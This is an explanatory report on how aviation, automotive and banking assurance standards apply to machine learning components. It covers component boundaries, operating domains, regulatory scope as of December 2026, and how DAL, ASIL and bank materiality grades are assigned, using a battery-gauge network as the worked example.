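# Mapping Aviation, Automotive and Banking Assurance Standards onto Machine Learning Components

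## What assurance standards require and why machine learning strains them

Aviation, carmaking and banking each have written standards for deciding when people may rely on software or a mathematical model. The aim is assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. The aviation and automotive standards were developed for software that people design by hand from a written specification. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data instead, and some of the evidence the standards call for either cannot exist for such a model or proves less than it does for ordinary code. Anyone who wants to put a neural network into an aircraft, or has to judge a supplier's claim that one complies, needs to know which evidence is affected.

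### The basic vocabulary

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car drifting across a lane boundary in traffic. Risk combines the severity of that harm with its likelihood. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system safety, counts as failures both a part that stops and a part that does the wrong thing. It distinguishes failures from errors, which are mistakes people make in requirements, design, building or operation. An error can remain in a system for years before it causes a failure.

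Hardware breaks more or less at random, so engineers can measure how often it fails. Software fails when conditions trigger a mistake in its design, and only a change to the design removes the problem. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a critique of how AI developers borrow safety methods, Khlaaf (2023) calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures. Safety standards therefore mostly assign software a level of rigour, which sets how much development and checking work the developer must do based on how bad the consequences of a failure could be.

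A requirement states what a system must do, or must never do. Khlaaf gives an example of each for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still create a hazard by violating the safety requirement, so hazard analysis must examine more than whether the product does its job.

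SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) uses "verification" to mean checking that engineers built the system as specified, and "validation" to mean checking that they specified the right thing. In banking, validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limits. Machine learning engineers use a "validation set", a batch of data for choosing settings during development. A supplier who writes that a model "has been validated" could mean any of the three, so it's worth asking which.

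### Three traditions

Aviation assurance aims to prevent death and injury, mainly of the people on board. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, assess what would happen if each were lost or malfunctioned, and rate the severity from no safety effect to catastrophic, which means multiple fatalities and usually the loss of the aeroplane. The severity determines how improbable the event must be and the design assurance level of the software involved, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Software developers then work through the objectives for that level in DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the airborne software standard. The FAA approves the product in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves it in Europe. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one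 way to comply with the safety regulations, which are legally binding, but a manufacturer may propose another. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, the alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval. Few applicants will propose an alternative lightly, because they cannot know in advance whether the authority will accept it.

Carmakers use two international standards. ISO 26262, in its 2018 edition, covers functional safety, which concerns harm to people from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It sets the required rigour by automotive safety integrity level, from A (lowest) to D (highest). ISO 21448, from 2022, covers performance insufficiencies, which are limitations that cause harm even though nothing has broken and the design was followed. A typical case is a camera system that misses a pedestrian against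 a low sun, and analysts look for the conditions that cause such cases. Neither standard is law in itself, though carmakers commonly write ISO 26262 into contracts with suppliers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, while in Europe a public authority approves the vehicle type before sale.

In banking the harm is mostly financial. Model risk is the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on a model's output, such as losses or errors in financial statements. The main American text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026. Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first use, monitors it afterwards, and subjects it throughout to effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence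 and standing to force changes. Those reviewers can work for the bank, and the guidance does not set up outside approval of individual models. The guidance is not binding, and departing from it will not by itself draw supervisory criticism, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. It does not cover generative or agentic AI.

### Rules about process, product and argument

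DO-178C is the clearest example of a standard that regulates process. It sets out objectives for how a team plans, writes and checks software, activities that would meet those objectives, and the evidence that shows the team has met them. A team can comply without measuring how often its software fails, because the standard is based on the idea that disciplined work finds and removes errors.

Rules about product performance apply to the finished product, regardless of how it was made. Under the FAA's system safety guidance, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. These requirements are the same for a neural network as for a hydraulic pump.

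An argument-based approach gives developers more choice of evidence. In a safety case, for example, the developer states a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence so that a reviewer can judge the whole argument. The Overarching Properties, a newer argument-based framework for aviation, came from a working group involving NASA and the FAA. Its three top-level claims are that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the implementation matches it under foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

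*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the framework to a small neural network that uses current and voltage to identify the colour of an LED connected to an aircraft's computer. For emergency lighting, the network would need level A. Writing out the argument revealed that the team could not show that its list of operating conditions was complete, had no measure of how much test data was enough, and could not be sure it had found every source of unintended behaviour. A checklist might not expose such gaps. However, an argument relies more on the reviewer, who must first agree that the proposed evidence is the right kind.

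### How a model is trained and tested

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers collect examples paired with correct answers. An algorithm repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers choose settings using a validation set, then measure performance on a test set that they did not use in training.

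In the LED project, one person collected the training and tuning data, another collected the test data, and a third collected data under altered conditions, such as different temperatures. The network misclassified some yellow LEDs at the higher temperatures, although no component had failed and no programmer had made a mistake. A test score applies to data like the test data, so assurance work relies heavily on the operating domain, the stated conditions under which a component is meant to work and for which its evidence is valid.

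Developers can freeze a network's parameters after training, and it then changes no more than other software does. Some systems keep adjusting in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, distinguishes the first kind as "learned" AI and the second as "learning" AI, and calls for different safety methods for each.

A language model uses the same sort of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing, then train it further to answer in ways people prefer. Its input can be any text, and many answers to one question may be acceptable, so a simple error rate seldom captures its performance. It is also usually a general-purpose model, which one organisation trains for many uses and others build into products. Khlaaf argues that the risks of such a model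 are intractable to evaluate without a defined operating domain, because there are too many possible applications. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no approval for a "generic" vehicle.

### Four assumptions that training breaks

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write consensus standards for the aviation industry, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. In 2021 the committee published its first document, a "statement of concerns" numbered AIR6988 in the United States and ER-022 in Europe. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes it as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". According to Warwick's *Aviation Week* article *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the document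 concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing on the standard the committee was drafting, reduced the concerns to three: systems learn from data instead of being engineered from requirements, people cannot directly understand the resulting designs, and traceability is lacking. Structural testing is a fourth difficulty.

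In aviation software, engineers refine system requirements into high-level and then low-level requirements, and programmers write code from those, so the program's behaviour is supposed to follow from the written requirements. For a trained model, developers specify the data, the measure of success and the learning algorithm, and the behaviour follows from these only indirectly. According to Khlaaf, the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Developers can still require, for instance, that the network recognise an object 98% of the time, and tests can show that it does. Luettig and colleagues point out that someone must then show that the remaining 2% does not endanger the aircraft and that the 98% figure holds for unseen data.

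Traceability lets reviewers check ordinary software piece by piece. They can pick a line of code and ask which requirement it serves, and a line that serves none is suspect. Reviewers cannot trace an individual neural network parameter to a requirement in this way. They can trace the system's requirements to requirements on the data, and from there to particular datasets, but they have no way to trace the datasets to what the network does.

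Reviewers also expect to understand the design. According to the FAA's roadmap, conventional aviation methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a system. An engineer can inspect all of a network's parameters but can't tell from them why the network mistook one LED for another. Tools for explaining models, such as the sensitivity analysis Luettig and colleagues used, help explain particular outputs but fall well short of explaining every aspect of a system.

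Testers of ordinary software also measure coverage by recording which parts of the code their tests exercise. At the highest level of rigour, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test or a function nobody asked for. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, so a handful of inputs will exercise nearly all of it. The coverage score is then close to perfect but almost useless as evidence, because the network's behaviour lies in its parameters. Researchers tried counting active neurons instead of lines of code, but this measure, called neuron coverage, proved ineffective.

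These assumptions belong to the aviation and automotive traditions. Banks have long used statistical models fitted to data, and the Federal Reserve's guidance allows a reviewer to rely on interpretability measures or comparison with other models where evaluating the theory is less practical. Even in an aircraft or a car, the program around the model is ordinary software, and the established methods still work on it. They are also needed there, since Khlaaf cites a case in which a coding error produced an invalid number that led to uncontrolled acceleration.

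### Mapping and its three verdicts

For each requirement in a standard, a mapping lists what would satisfy the requirement's purpose for a machine learning component, or records that nothing would. A component here is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, treated as one unit. Each requirement gets one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from aviation |
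|---|---|---|
| Direct counterpart | The requirement applies as written | Functional hazard assessment, which asks what the loss or malfunction of a function would do to the aircraft |
| Replacement evidence | Different evidence serves the same purpose | Specified datasets and their statistics, in the place of low-level software requirements |
| No counterpart | No known evidence serves the purpose for this component | Structural coverage of the network's learned behaviour |

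The hazard assessment still applies because it concerns the function, not the technology, and SAE International and EUROCAE kept it in their draft. Luettig and colleagues describe data as acting as the layer of low-level requirements, but in the same passage they concede the gap between requirements and behaviour, so datasets replace that layer only partly. The "no counterpart" judgement reflects current knowledge, and a better measure of coverage could change it.

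People try to map existing assurance methods onto machine learning partly because those methods have worked so well. The FAA's roadmap adopts the principle of using existing aviation requirements and methods for AI except where they prove inadequate. It credits the industry's safety record to clear responsibility, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and management of risk in service. There are also few alternatives, because standards normally record established practice, and the aviation industry cannot gain much practice with certified machine learning until there is an accepted way to certify it.

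Khlaaf objects that when developers borrow the terms of an established safety method without its rigour, the method's reputation may lead customers and regulators to believe that the system has properties nobody has shown. One of her examples is failure modes and effects analysis, a hardware technique that AI developers have adopted. It examines a system one part at a time, where each part has a known function and a measured rate of random failure. It was never meant to catch harm that arises from the behaviour of a whole system.

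She does not oppose borrowing itself. Her own proposal takes hazard analysis from an American military standard and the operating domain from self-driving cars. Her dispute with the mappers is therefore narrower than it looks, and is about whether they admit where a mapping fails. If a supplier's compliance table marks structural coverage as "met" because of neuron coverage, it wrongly credits the network with meeting a requirement designed for a different kind of software. Leaving the cell empty would inform the reader better.

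## Defining the component and checking which standards accept it

Whoever writes a mapping must first say where the component begins and ends, then state its operating domain and check whether the standard covers that kind of component. The answer has changed several times since 2024 and will change again.

### Drawing the boundary

Suppose a company is building a landing aid. A camera films the runway, a program crops and rescales each picture, and a neural network marks the runway's corners. Another program calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and sends it to a display. If the company draws the boundary around the network alone, an engineer could later change the rescaling program without reassessing the evidence for the network. The network would then receive pictures unlike those in its tests. If the boundary instead runs from the camera to the display, ordinary code that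 established methods handle well has to go through a process meant for trained models.

The aviation industry's draft standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, takes a position between the two. SAE International and EUROCAE define a "machine learning constituent" as the models plus the data processing needed to run them, in hardware, software or both. In the landing aid, the constituent includes the rescaling program because the network cannot run without it. It excludes the camera and display. On the most natural reading, it also excludes the position calculation, which uses the network's output but does not help produce it.

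Aviation engineers divide a system into items, each a piece of hardware or software with its own assurance work. A constituent may contain several items, for instance if the rescaling program and the network are separate software. It may also be part of a single item, alongside conventional code. In that case, the team would have to specify which of the item's functions follow the new standard and which follow DO-178C. The draft keeps the older standards in place around the constituent: ARP4754B for aircraft systems, DO-178C for conventional software and DO-254 for conventional electronic hardware.

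ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and uses the term "AI element". In ISO 26262, an element can be a whole system, a component, a hardware part or a single software unit. A supplier could therefore use "AI element" for a single network or for the full chain from camera to brake command, so a reviewer should ask for a diagram showing what the element includes. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to harmful behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. It also applies to AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety.

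The US Federal Reserve's guidance defines a model as any complex quantitative technique or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that don't rest on such theory. The definition therefore covers a network that estimates the probability that a borrower will default, but not a rule that rejects every applicant whose estimated probability is above 10%, even though the lending decision depends on both. The guidance partly makes up for this by linking model risk to use, so even an accurate, well-designed model can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

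A practical test works under all three definitions. If changing a part would make the model's existing test results unreliable, that part belongs inside the boundary. For a language model, this includes the standing instructions sent with every request, any documents the system retrieves, and the settings that control how much the answers vary. The aviation wording about data processing covers these reasonably well, but the banking definition does not mention them. A bank that records only the language model's name leaves out much of what determines the answers.

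### Stating the operating domain

Defining a component means setting its boundary and the operating domain in which its evidence holds. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions for an early meeting with an applicant about the task the system supports, the decisions or actions it may influence, the limits of its intended domain, and the uses it should not have. The last question is easy to forget, but its answer helps a later reviewer most because it records which uses the developer has already ruled out.

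EASA's latest draft guidance on AI uses two such descriptions, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay that explains the document to non-experts. The operational domain describes conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in finer detail for the AI. For the landing aid, the operational domain might list runway types, approach angles and visibility. The operational design domain might list image brightness, blur and the smallest runway, in pixels, that the network must recognise.

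The essay reports that EASA treats this pair as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a written rule, so they show instead that the system produced it under conditions they had declared the system could handle. This is weaker than traceability because a network can be wrong even in the middle of its domain, and the declaration is only as reliable as the tests that cover those conditions.

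Declaring a domain also helps only if someone can tell when the system has left it. The LED classifier described earlier misread some yellow lights at higher temperatures. Its developers could exclude those errors by declaring a maximum temperature, but this would protect people only if the aircraft measured the temperature near the LED and ignored the classifier above the limit. Detecting image blur or an unfamiliar runway marking is itself difficult.

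In banking, the nearest equivalent is the intended use. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis and review its controls. For example, if a bank fitted a credit model to salaried applicants, using it to assess self-employed applicants would be such an extension, even if the software had not changed.

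AI agents, which take actions as well as producing answers, need a list of permissions too. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing banks' use of AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Engineers can enforce most of that list with ordinary access controls. The list limits the damage an agent can do more effectively than it limits the agent's inputs, because it does not restrict what text the agent may encounter.

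### EASA's levels of AI

European aviation documents also classify a system by how it divides decisions between people and the AI. This scale is separate from the design assurance level, which depends on the consequences of failure. A system that only advises a pilot is low on EASA's scale, but bad advice at the wrong moment could still have serious consequences.

The September paper sets out four levels, and mefby's essay describes how the latest draft subdivides the upper three:

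| Level | What the AI does | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1 | Supports a person who makes every decision | 1A sharpens what the person perceives; 1B helps the person choose |
| 2 | Selects and carries out actions under human oversight | 2A helps the user reach the user's own goal; 2B works with the user towards a shared goal |
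| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A has a remote person who can step in when alerted; 3B has nobody |

The landing aid would be Level 1A if it only outlined the runway on a display and Level 1B if it recommended abandoning the approach. It would be Level 2 if it steered the aircraft while the pilot could override it. A software update could raise the aid to Level 2 without changing the network, which is one reason to record the level with the boundary.

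### Which documents cover which components

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. Several entries could change within weeks, so anyone relying on them should check again.

| Document | Status | Techniques admitted | Highest level admitted | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished; target 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, frozen before use | DAL C, or AL 3 / SWAL 2 for air traffic systems | Not named; the training limits appear to exclude most |
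| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised machine learning | EASA Level 2 | Generative AI left to a later extension |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI | EASA Level 3 | Admitted under strict limits on criticality, according to mefby |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published December 2024 | AI in safety-related systems of production road vehicles | No ceiling in its scope | Not named in its scope |
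| SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Issued 17 April 2026; not binding | Statistical and quantitative models; AI that is neither generative nor agentic | No fixed levels | Excluded as generative AI |
| OCC examiner framework | Issued 4 November 2026; no requirements for banks | AI generally, but mainly generative and agentic | No ceiling; illustrative risk tiers | Covered |

**Aviation.** Developers cannot use ED-324/ARP6983 if the functional hazard assessment leads to a level above DAL C, the middle of the five levels. The document also excludes cybersecurity and human factors. These limits come from Draft 7, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, and later ballots may have changed them.

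The committee has missed its dates before. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. That date looks like a year-end placeholder, since the page also gives 31 December 2020 for the statement of concerns, which the committee dates to 30 April 2021. A report of use cases illustrating how to apply the standard has a target of June 2027, so the first users may have to apply it without worked examples. The FAA and EASA must also decide whether to accept the standard, as they did with DO-178C, so publication alone will not be enough for an applicant.

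The briefing does not mention language models, but their training makes them hard to fit into the standard's first issue. Engineers usually call the first stage, predicting the next fragment of text, self-supervised learning, though a supplier could argue that it is a form of supervised learning. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The committee has left that technique for a second issue, and EUROCAE's gap analysis on it is also due in June 2027.

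EASA is working on two tracks. Its notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, is a step towards regulation. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI will come later. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

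EASA's concept papers are guidance published ahead of regulation. The latest final version, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. When EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment, it said the new version added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3. On 5 December, EASA's download page still labelled it "Proposed".

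The two tracks treat language models differently. EASA's September paper still lists large language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion, whereas Mefby's essay reports that Proposed Issue 03 brings them into scope. The essay reports that Issue 03 cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, subject to strict criticality limits and careful evaluation of performance, but it does not specify the limits. It also reports that EASA confines Issue 03 to AI built for specific jobs, so approval would cover only a defined use of a language model. A supplier who cites Issue 03 in support of a language model should be able to produce the relevant passage and limit, and should acknowledge that the document is a draft.

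**Cars.** ISO/PAS 8800 is the only published industry standard in the table. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard but must later convert into one or withdraw. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only safety-related vehicle systems, so it would apply to a language model that helped plan the car's path but not to one that only picked music. Even when a model is in scope, its developer may not be able to produce the evidence.

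**Banking.** The April 2026 guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC, replaced the 2011 guidance known to bankers as SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin also rescinded the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. A validation report from 2025 may properly cite any of these documents, but a new report that cites them is out of date. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

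A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does not define either term, which leaves awkward cases. Suppose a language model extracts income from applicants' letters, and a conventional credit model uses the figure. Only the credit model is in scope, but validating it includes checking the quality of its inputs, so the bank still has to examine the extracted figures.

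In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December. The OCC did issue an examiner framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order of September 2026, the OCC (2026) uses that term for what it previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and advancing capabilities, so it covers even a modest customer service chatbot. The framework leaves the April exclusion in place. In it, the OCC confirms that the model risk guidance applies to non-generative, non-agentic systems and describes the framework as "more applicable" to the rest. Only the OCC issued the framework, whereas three agencies issued the guidance.

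### When a standard excludes the component

A developer cannot claim compliance with a standard that excludes the component, but may still use the standard's reasoning. The Federal Reserve's guidance comes close to recommending this. The footnote that excludes generative AI adds that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework notes that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, though a bank may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks, partly because outputs vary from run to run and suppliers update their models continuously.

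How much of the draft a developer can use for an excluded component depends on the reason for the exclusion. The aviation committee deferred reinforcement learning because it has not yet done the analysis, so a team using that technique could still sensibly adopt the draft's approach to defining a constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the DAL C ceiling, however, as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Meeting the draft's objectives would therefore not be enough for a DAL B component. The team would also need further evidence, and the authority's agreement that this evidence was sufficient.

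A bank that uses a language model to summarise complaints could write: "We used the April 2026 guidance to plan independent review and monitoring. The guidance excludes generative AI, and we do not claim that this system meets it." Readers would then know that the method came from the guidance but does not carry its authority for this system. "Validated in line with SR 26-2" would be false. Even for an ordinary credit model, "SR 26-2 compliant" makes little sense, since the guidance sets no enforceable standards.

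Sometimes it is better to use the model as a tool than to put it in the product. EASA's September paper proposes that a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that people can rely on it) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer could have a language model draft test cases under this condition. If the team checked only a sample of the drafts and relied on the rest, EASA would expect it to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

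An applicant whose component is not covered by any document can approach the authority. EASA encourages early, non-binding technical discussions about new uses, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that NPA 2025-07 is meant to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. These discussions don't grant approval, but the applicant can learn that a boundary or operating domain is unacceptable before spending money on collecting data for it.

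## Assigning the level of rigour

Once a component is in scope, its developers must decide how much checking it needs. In aviation and carmaking, they base the decision on what could happen if the component went wrong. Banks also consider how likely the model is to be wrong.

One neural network can serve as an example for aviation, automotive and banking. It uses a lithium battery's voltage, current and temperature to estimate how much energy the battery can hold and how much is left. Suppose a maker of electric training aircraft, a carmaker and a bank that leases out electric cars all buy it. The bank wants it because a used electric car's price depends heavily on its battery.

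### From hazard assessment to design assurance level

Aviation engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they rate the worst credible effect of each loss or malfunction. The table combines the FAA's 2024 ratings for large aeroplanes with the levels DO-178C assigns to them.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
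| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

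Because the assessment concerns the function, not the technology, a battery gauge should get the same rating whether it uses a neural network or a simple formula. If a supplier assigns a lower rating after switching to a neural network, a reviewer should ask why.

Engineers rate a missing output separately from a misleading one. In sample ratings for small aeroplanes flying on instruments, the FAA lists total loss of the altitude display as hazardous and a misleading display without warning as catastrophic. In the trainer, a student who sees a blank battery gauge can land early, but one who trusts a gauge that reads too high may run out of power away from the airfield. Misleading output matters more for a neural network, because the network usually returns a plausible number even for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

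A forced landing could kill or seriously injure someone on board, so the aircraft maker would probably rate the misleading gauge as hazardous. In an airliner, that rating leads to level B. A table in the FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E of November 2011, instead gives level C for a primary system in the lightest class. The maker would need the FAA's agreement to put an electric aircraft in that class. It would also have to check that the table still applies, because the FAA has since rewritten the underlying rules.

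An applicant can also count on the crew's response when rating severity. The FAA expects the applicant to verify that the system gives the necessary indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so analysts assume the crew will complete any task judged reasonable, and the severity rating can depend on that assumption. The small-aeroplane guidance allows analysts to assign a probability of one to the crew completing such a task.

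The rating also determines whether some components can go ahead. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA says it will initially accept no machine learning constituent that contains DAL A or B items. It also rules out lowering the levels of items inside the constituent, which engineers can sometimes justify in conventional systems through redundancy. The trainer's gauge would be acceptable at level C, while the airliner's would exceed the limit. This gives an applicant a strong commercial reason to prefer "major" to "hazardous", so reviewers should look most closely at ratings just below the cutoff.

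### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Under ISO 26262:2018, engineers rate a hazardous event, which pairs a malfunction with a driving situation. Here, the battery gauge reads too high and the car loses drive power on a motorway. The team gives the event three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Another car could hit the slowing car from behind at motorway speed, so the team chooses S3.
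- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often cars are in the situation. Motorway driving takes up more than 10% of average operating time, which gives E4.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily people can avoid the harm. The team judges that at least 90% of drivers, but fewer than 99%, would coast safely to the hard shoulder, which gives C2.

The standard's table then gives the ASIL. These are the entries for S3:

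| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | **C** | D |

QM stands for "quality management" and means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. The example is rated ASIL C. The carmaker assigns that level to a safety goal, such as preventing an unexpected loss of drive, and then to the parts that must achieve it.

None of the three ratings covers how often the gauge reads too high. Exposure measures time spent on motorways. A supplier who argues for E2 because "the network is rarely wrong" has confused how often the situation occurs with how often the fault does, and is using the component's assumed reliability to reduce the work meant to establish it.

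Controllability is hard to judge without trials, and a small change in it can change the ASIL. If 99% of drivers could cope, the rating would be C1 and the result ASIL B. If the carmaker put the same network, with its parameters unchanged, in a driverless taxi that had no other way of reaching the hard shoulder, the rating would be C3 and the result ASIL D.

### Materiality and inherent risk in banking

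Under the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, a bank judges a model's materiality from its exposure and purpose. Exposure here means how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. The term has a different meaning in ISO 26262. The bank judges purpose qualitatively, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risk generally count as riskier than others.

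Suppose a large lessor has $6 billion of electric cars on lease and uses the network to estimate what they will be worth when customers return them. If the network overestimates the condition of their batteries, the lessor will charge too little for every lease and may overstate its assets. Both exposure and purpose point to high materiality. A small lessor with $40 million of cars might use the same network only to choose which returned cars a mechanic should inspect first. It could reasonably call the model immaterial and do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for any change in use that would make it material.

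The bank considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, assumptions, input quality and data limitations. A neural network would usually score worse on complexity than a simple depreciation formula. The inherent risk would be similar for the two lessors, though somewhat higher for one with poorer battery records. The guidance also covers aggregate risk. For example, if the large lessor uses the battery estimate in both its pricing and its loss forecasts, a bias in that estimate would affect both.

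The guidance contains no formula for combining these judgements. Each bank may create its own tiers, so "tier 1" may mean different things at different banks.

### Why the grades cannot be converted

| | Training aircraft | Car | Large lessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or death in a forced landing | Injury or death in a motorway collision | Losses and misstated assets |
| How people's responses count | Within the severity rating | As a separate controllability rating | No such term |
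| What else matters | Class of aircraft | Time spent in the driving situation | Portfolio size, purpose, inherent risk |
| Result | DAL C | ASIL C | High materiality |

The aircraft and the car both get a C by coincidence. The letters run in opposite directions, since A is the highest level in aviation and the lowest in cars. Reversing one would not make the scales match, because the two grades change for different reasons.

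If the carmaker added an independent low-voltage alarm that gave drivers a few minutes' notice, controllability might improve to C1, which would lower the result to ASIL B. The large lessor's grade would stay the same, because the alarm would not correct a resale estimate. If the lessor tripled its fleet, its exposure would rise, but the grades for the car and the aircraft would not change. If the aircraft maker put the gauge in a commuter aeroplane, the primary system would rise from level C to level B under the FAA's small-aeroplane table, even if the severity rating stayed at hazardous.

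A supplier who has developed the network to ASIL C can still offer its test data and development records to the aircraft maker, who may well be able to reuse some of them. The ASIL C grade itself doesn't carry over, because the carmaker derived it from hazards involving motorways and drivers. The aircraft maker must do its own hazard assessment and then check whether the supplier's evidence is sufficient for the level of rigour it requires.

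### A level is not a failure rate

In the aviation table above, the severity of the failure condition determines both the software level and the probability beside it, but neither is derived from the other. Readers often wrongly conclude that level A software must fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aviation software, encourages that reading by printing a "failure rate" column beside the levels in its summary of DO-178C.

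The 10⁻⁹ figure began as a budget for a whole aircraft. According to the FAA's history of the number, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. Checking that every hazard together stayed within that total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

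10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA intends these values only for hazards that engineers can analyse statistically, and says they are not accident-rate goals. Meeting a value is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Numerical failure probabilities have traditionally had no direct role for software, which does not fail at random. EASA says software reliability is "not quantified per se". Analysts calculate how often the computer or its input signals might fail, and rely on disciplined development to keep mistakes in the program acceptably unlikely.

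No rule can convert the assurance levels in the FAA's table for small aeroplanes into failure rates. For primary systems, level C appears beside probabilities from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷, a thousandfold range. The table also lists 10⁻⁷ beside level C for a catastrophic condition in one class of aircraft and beside level B for a hazardous condition in another.

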